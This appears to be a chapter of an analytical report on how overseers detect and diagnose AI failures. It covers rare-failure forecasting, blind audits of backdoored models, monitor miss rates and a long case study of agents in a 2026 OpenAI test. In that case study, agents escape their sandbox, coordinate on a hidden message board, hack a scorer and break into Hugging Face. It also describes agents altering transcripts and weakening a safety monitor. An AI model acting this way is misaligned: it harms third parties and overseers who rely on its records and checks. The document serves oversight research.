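When OpenAI published this account, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks with no serious circumvention that the company had observed. This is another clean record, but it covers only a short period. The episode is a good argument for releasing a new model to a few closely monitored users first, because monitoring revealed behavior that the tests had missed. It is weaker evidence about concealed failures, because this model's output openly described what it was doing.

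### Extrapolating from near-failures

Even when a model never fails in testing, some prompts are more likely than others to make it fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures they had not yet seen. They measured the probability that a prompt would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They could calculate even a very small probability from the probabilities the model gave to each word of such an answer, without waiting for the answer to appear.

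They then looked at how the worst prompts got worse as the number of prompts grew. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of a dangerous answer that only one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds, they found that for large *n*, approximately:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

Here *C* and *k* are constants the researchers estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose *Q*(100) is 1 in 100 million and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros halved, from eight to four, when the number of prompts rose tenfold. If the pattern continues, *Q*(10,000) is 1 in 100 and *Q*(100,000) is 1 in 10. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no dangerous answer, but could predict that one prompt among 100,000 will produce such an answer a tenth of the time.

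The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Of all such forecasts of the worst prompt, 34% underestimated the risk.

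This method answers part of the sceptical argument, because it can forecast failures that nobody has observed. But someone must first specify the failure, so the method can't predict an unfamiliar one. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that prompts in use would be of the same kind as the test prompts. A model that hides a goal during tests would break that assumption. Its probability of misbehaving might be near zero on every prompt that looks like a test and high on the first that doesn't, with no gradual rise to extrapolate from.

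### Planted failures and blind audits

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden tendency to exploit its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it. In another such exercise, auditors who could only query the models and read their answers failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

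Three successes out of four are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Human audits are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator and made many more models for it to investigate.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either example conversations or 40,000 artificial documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt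 ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the suspect model's internal activity helped somewhat with models trained on documents and the weaker secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the investigator succeeded slightly less often with these tools than with chat alone.

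The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on example conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On those harder models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An overseer would need to know which group a real hidden goal resembles to quote a miss rate for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows this about future models. Their result directly supports the sceptic's claim that substitutes can differ in ways that affect detection.

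It is less clear whether a natural fault would be easier or harder to detect than the faults in these models. A brief round of extra training seems to leave a compact trace in a model's activity, so a goal that formed gradually over months of training could be harder to find. But these models were specially trained to keep a secret, and a model with a natural fault might not be. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also have done better.

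The scoring was generous too. The investigator could assume that there was something to find, and nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. An overseer who audits a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal, and would have to do a lot of work to sort through ten guesses of which at most one is true.

Testing a detector on faults that researchers deliberately trained into a model can show that the detector is inadequate more easily than it can show that the detector works. If the detector misses these planted faults, there is little reason to expect it to find better-hidden ones. Finding all of them is necessary but not sufficient, because the overseer still has to argue that the real failure would leave similar traces.

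### Comparing imperfect tests without an answer key

A detector's miss rate can sometimes be measured without known failures, contrary to the sceptic's starting point. Medical researchers often have two imperfect tests for a disease and no certain way to tell who has it. The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that the two tests can be enough to estimate how often each one is wrong.

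The simplest example has two monitors that never raise a false alarm. Monitor A finds 80 failures, monitor B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. So A found 40 of B's 50, or 80%. If the monitors' misses are independent, A also found about 80% of all the failures, so there were about 100. Together the monitors found 90, so we can estimate that they both missed about 10, without having a list of all the failures.

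Real monitors do raise false alarms, which adds unknowns. Let π be the base rate, *s* each monitor's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the share of sessions that both monitors flag is:

π · *s*A · *s*B + (1 − π) · *f*A · *f*B

There are similar equations for the sessions that only A flags and those that only B flags. That makes three equations, too few to solve for five unknowns. Hui and Walter's solution was to apply the same two tests to a second group with a different base rate. An overseer might use coding sessions as one group and customer-service sessions as the other. The second group adds three equations but only one unknown, its own base rate, so there are now six of each. For this to work, each monitor must be equally accurate in both groups and better than guessing.

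This estimate is reliable only if the two monitors' errors are independent. Suppose both monitors read the chain of thought, and another 100 failures left no trace there. The counts would still be 80, 50 and 40, and the estimate of missed failures would still be 10, although the true number would be 110.

Butler and Finelli had the same objection to programs that vote. Using monitors that rely on different evidence, such as network logs and a probe, makes shared blind spots less likely. But a capable model trying to avoid detection would have a reason to evade both, and would tend to succeed against both in the same sessions. So the method doesn't require known failures, but it assumes that the monitors miss failures independently, which is hardest to defend for the failure of most concern.

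### Reviewing a sample of what passed

OpenAI measures one of its detectors, a set of probes that screen its models' internal activity, in a simpler way. An AI reviewer checks everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they let through. The company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish.

Suppose a million sessions pass the probes, and a reviewer reads 50,000 of them and finds 5 failures. The sample is a twentieth of the total, so the probes probably missed about 5 × 20 = 100 failures, though with a count as small as 5, the true figure could be anywhere between about 30 and 230. If the reviewer also confirmed 400 failures among the sessions that the probes flagged, the probes caught about 400 out of 500, a miss rate of 20%. If the reviewer had found no failures in the 50,000, there could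 still be up to 60 missed failures in the million, by the rule of three.

This avoids much of the sceptical argument, because nobody has to know in advance which sessions are failures or what kind they will be. It is also practical for quite rare failures, since an AI reviewer can read 50,000 sessions and a person can't. But the estimate counts only failures that the reviewer can recognise. If the reviewer recognises one in four of the failures it reads, the probes missed about 400. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, the estimate will leave that kind out, however large the sample is.

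The sample also leaves out training runs of the most advanced models and the internal use of Codex, which, according to NDTV Profit, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. For that work, overseers need to know what the reviewer misses. They could have a more thorough investigator, with access to network logs and the agent's whole history, check a random sample of what the reviewer clears, and have human experts check a sample of what the investigator clears. Each check would measure what the previous one missed, until no better reviewer was available. The sceptic's conclusion still holds for any failure the last reviewer can't recognise.

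## From a noticed anomaly to a diagnosis

Sometimes a detector works but the failure happens anyway. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd network activity by agents in a test. Staff found that the agents were using a shared server to exchange messages, and decided the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents running the same test broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Getting from an odd observation to a diagnosis takes three steps:

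- Noticing means that a person or a monitor registers something unusual.
- Recognising means judging that the AI system has failed, and that the cause isn't a user's mistake, a broken server or the system doing its job.
- Explaining means finding the cause, well enough to predict when the failure will recur and what would stop it.

OpenAI's staff had noticed something by late May. They recognised a serious failure of their models on 19 and 20 July, and the explanation is still incomplete.

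### Sixty-eight days

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the agents all installed software from one shared server, and found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

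METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent, unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for both models to measure their full ability.

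The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody | |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | It observed both, but the leaders of the July response didn't grasp their significance |
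| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call responders | They linked it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought the server down | Security responders | They found that agents had taken control of the server, and repaired it as a security matter |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody | |
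| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Security responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |

The last alert came 68 days after the first note, and nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face until the next day. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in, and that it had come across OpenAI's server in its investigation. Neither company's records alone had been enough to identify the attacker.

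The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters timeline in which employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. That fits OpenAI's account, which puts the alert at midday on the 19th. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

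### Why nobody joined the signs

By early July, different people at OpenAI knew about the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the takeover of the server. The on-call responders had identified the board a week earlier, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about it or understand why messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day in August. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

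Dividing evidence among teams can make all of it look weak. Suppose one test in 1,000 involves a serious loss of control, and three teams each see a different sign that is five times as likely in such a test as in a normal one. Each team alone would put the probability of a serious loss of control at about 0.5%. If the signs were independent, someone who saw all three would put it at about 11%.

Each sign also had an innocent explanation. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an agent that probes a network may look as if it is doing its job. The same activity from an agent that fills in expense claims would have been much stronger evidence of a failure. This may be why the responders let the test continue, but OpenAI hasn't published their reasons.

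The security response in July was sensible for an ordinary break-in. The responders worked out how the intruder had got in, closed that route, removed the exposed passwords and told the maker of the server software about the flaw. None of this showed why the agents had broken in or whether they would do it again. An overseer who had recognised a failure of the model would also have wanted to read the agents' chains of thought, which described what they were doing quite openly. OpenAI had monitors that could read those chains of thought, but it wasn't running the monitors on these tests.

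OpenAI is now writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. These behaviours include unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would not have had to decide for themselves whether a message board was important.

### Replaying the incident

In August OpenAI claimed that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In October it reported that in a replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

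The replay is weak evidence about how well the monitor would detect the next incident, because OpenAI had used hindsight to make it better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved in this one, as the company acknowledged in August. The replay does show that the improved monitor could detect this incident, and a monitor that missed it even after those improvements would have been useless.

The 30-minute figure also depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), about three days before the breach. An alert a little over 30 hours before the breach would have come on 9 or 10 July, when agents would already have had some internet access for more than a day.

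A larger problem is that the replay tests only detection. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly identified its source. A second alert would have helped only if they had treated it differently. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false, and this rule may therefore matter more than the new detectors. Whether people follow such a rule depends on how many false alarms they get, which a replay of one incident can't show.

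For an independent test, OpenAI could stop changing the monitor and give it to outsiders. They would run it on records of an incident that the monitor's developers had never studied, mixed with thousands of ordinary sessions, and count the misses and false alarms.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour:

- Reward hacking: the agents looked for ways to cheat on the test.
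- Persistence: they rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.
- Unauthorised communication: agents that should have worked alone shared discoveries and divided up the work.
- Adopting one another's goals: agents acted on requests from other agents without consistently questioning them.

The agents' message board contains evidence about their persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

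This doesn't quite show that unsolvable tasks make agents cheat. OpenAI also found that agents used the board more when they were allowed more reasoning. An agent with an unsolvable task can't finish early, so it has more time to find the board. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare agents that had worked equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

OpenAI traced the reward hacking to training. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the test to get the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. So did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, which OpenAI thinks spread from exercises where agents were allowed to work together. This timing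 is consistent with training being the cause, but OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

The fourth pattern appears in the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead as if it had received permission. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them posted on the board that the attack was off-task. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

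OpenAI calls the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for around 30%.

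Stolen answers would have been little use to many of these agents, because they had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the scorer to check how they had found a flag, but OpenAI's version didn't. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack on Hugging Face did nothing for their scores. OpenAI describes this mistake too, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

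The right remedy depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could keep the answers where no agent can reach them. That wouldn't stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer. Telling those agents how the scorer really worked might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would then have recorded excellent results that the agents got by cheating.

METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and it warns that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, helped with the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

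One innocent explanation, that the agents thought attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, looks unlikely. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was intended. METR searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, but the instructions support the same conclusion. Each agent was told to use one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail.

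Reward hacking alone doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent concerned only with its own score should refuse. Some of the volunteers had already concluded that they couldn't pass, so they had less to lose, but METR also found agents that shared discoveries with no benefit to their own task. Training in teamwork is a plausible cause, but METR couldn't test this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

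### Evidence that the agents had altered

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. In at least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, agents had altered parts of the record so that it no longer showed what they had run. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

All the alterations that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and they didn't try to change their chains of thought. In these cases, a reader could therefore learn about the tampering from the transcript itself.

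The 7% is a minimum, because METR's search missed some alterations, including one by the agent that had started the main message board, and a good enough forgery might leave no trace. METR thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely, because it would have expected to also see some tampering of intermediate quality, and it saw none.

Overseers normally use a transcript to check what an agent says about itself. If the agent can edit the transcript, that check loses much of its value, and the overseer needs a record that the agent couldn't reach. The break-in is well established because Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's. The claim that an agent stopped short of doing more damage is much less secure if the only evidence for it is the agent's own transcript.

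According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, though they could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log. METR couldn't address the difference because it hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

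The evidence also had more ordinary gaps. Some sandboxes had restarted and lost part of their history, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the shared server on 6 July.

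### Changing one suspected cause

Reading transcripts can suggest a cause. To test it, an investigator looks for a change that should have different effects depending on which explanation is correct, makes only that change, and reruns the situation many times.

Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated an apparent case of self-preservation in 2025. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or confused about whether finishing the problems was more important than allowing the shutdown.

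The researchers added an explicit instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the models stopped resisting. This result fits confusion better than self-preservation, because models trying to preserve themselves should have kept resisting when the shutdown was just as final as before.

That is good evidence for confusion in this setting. It doesn't rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation that a clear order can override, and a model may also infer from a very explicit instruction that it is being tested. It would help to also test the model when it has no work left to finish. If it still resists, unfinished work can't be the reason.

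OpenAI tried something similar after the breach. It built a test of how often models compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the conditions of its public products. But those conditions changed both the written instructions and the software around the model. To separate their effects, OpenAI would need to test the new instructions with the old software, and the old instructions with the new software. Suppose the rate fell from 20% to 0.2% with both changes. If it fell to 0.3% with the new instructions alone, the instructions would account for nearly all of the drop.

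Even then, a remedy that works doesn't always reveal the cause. Aspirin can stop a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The result does suggest that the models can stay within limits when their instructions emphasize those limits, so the problem isn't a lack of ability.

The repair of the shared server in July unintentionally tested whether one badly protected server was the whole cause of the trouble. OpenAI replaced the server and closed the known route, but within two days the agents had a new message board and another way to the internet. When a behaviour returns by a different route, the cause probably lies in the agents or in the task they have been given. Nobody seems to have drawn this conclusion at the time, and it would have been difficult to draw without knowing about the board.

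The most useful experiment would give the research model itself unsolvable tasks, with and without an accepted way to report that a task is impossible, and compare how often it tries to break out. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers had no access either. Restricting access was a reasonable safety measure, but it also removed the best means of finding out what had gone wrong. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run the experiment in a secure setting.

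### Agents that weakened a monitor

In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened a safety monitor, but had no satisfying explanation for why. An agent might weaken a monitor on purpose, which is close to what overseers fear most, or by accident through clumsy programming. The table lists four possible explanations and an experiment that could help test each.

| Possible explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
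|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood what the monitor was for, or made a programming mistake | Explain the monitor's purpose, or give the agent an unrelated program of similar difficulty | A clear explanation helps, or the agent damages the unrelated program about as often |
| The monitor was in the way of the task | Let the agent finish its task without touching the monitor | The agent leaves the monitor alone |
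| Training had rewarded getting past checks | Run a copy of the model from before that training | The earlier copy weakens the monitor less often |
| The agent was trying to reduce oversight of itself or other agents | Describe the same program as a monitor of AI agents in some runs and of warehouse temperatures in others | It weakens the monitor of AI agents more often, even when neither gets in its way |

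The first two explanations would be fairly reassuring, but confirming that there was an obstacle wouldn't make the behaviour harmless. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also treated security measures as obstacles to a task.

The warehouse experiment is the most direct test of the last explanation, but a positive result could mislead if the model detects that the situation is staged and behaves as the scenario suggests it should. Investigators should therefore use the ordinary work in which the cases arose and change as little as possible. They also have to measure how much the agent weakens the monitor, because slightly changing one setting and removing a whole check may have different causes.

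More than one explanation may be true. An agent could have learned in training to get past checks, but do so only when a check slows it down. In that case, either removing the obstacle or using the earlier copy would reduce the behaviour, and the investigators would need to test the changes both separately and together.

### Independent investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and METR considers this an excellent precedent. OpenAI still controlled much of the process, including which dates the investigators could study. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company.

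METR says it depends on good relations with AI companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. It acknowledges that these considerations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. Publishing everything would let many more people look for errors, but it could also give attackers working methods. For the most sensitive records, controlled access for qualified investigators may be better.

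METR had already proposed a broader investigation than the one it carried out. It would also ask whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The gaps in the Hugging Face case suggest which records a developer should keep for this:

- transcripts with the exact time of every action, stored where no agent can change them
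- separate logs from the network and from outside services, so that investigators can check the transcripts
- a copy of any shared server, made before anyone repairs or replaces it
- the model itself, in a secure setting where investigators can run experiments on it
- training records, including earlier checkpoints and the outputs that earned reward
- a record of every alert, who saw it, what they decided and why

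The last of these is easy to overlook because it concerns people rather than the model. The scope of METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's own response, so METR couldn't establish why the responders on 27 June let the test continue.
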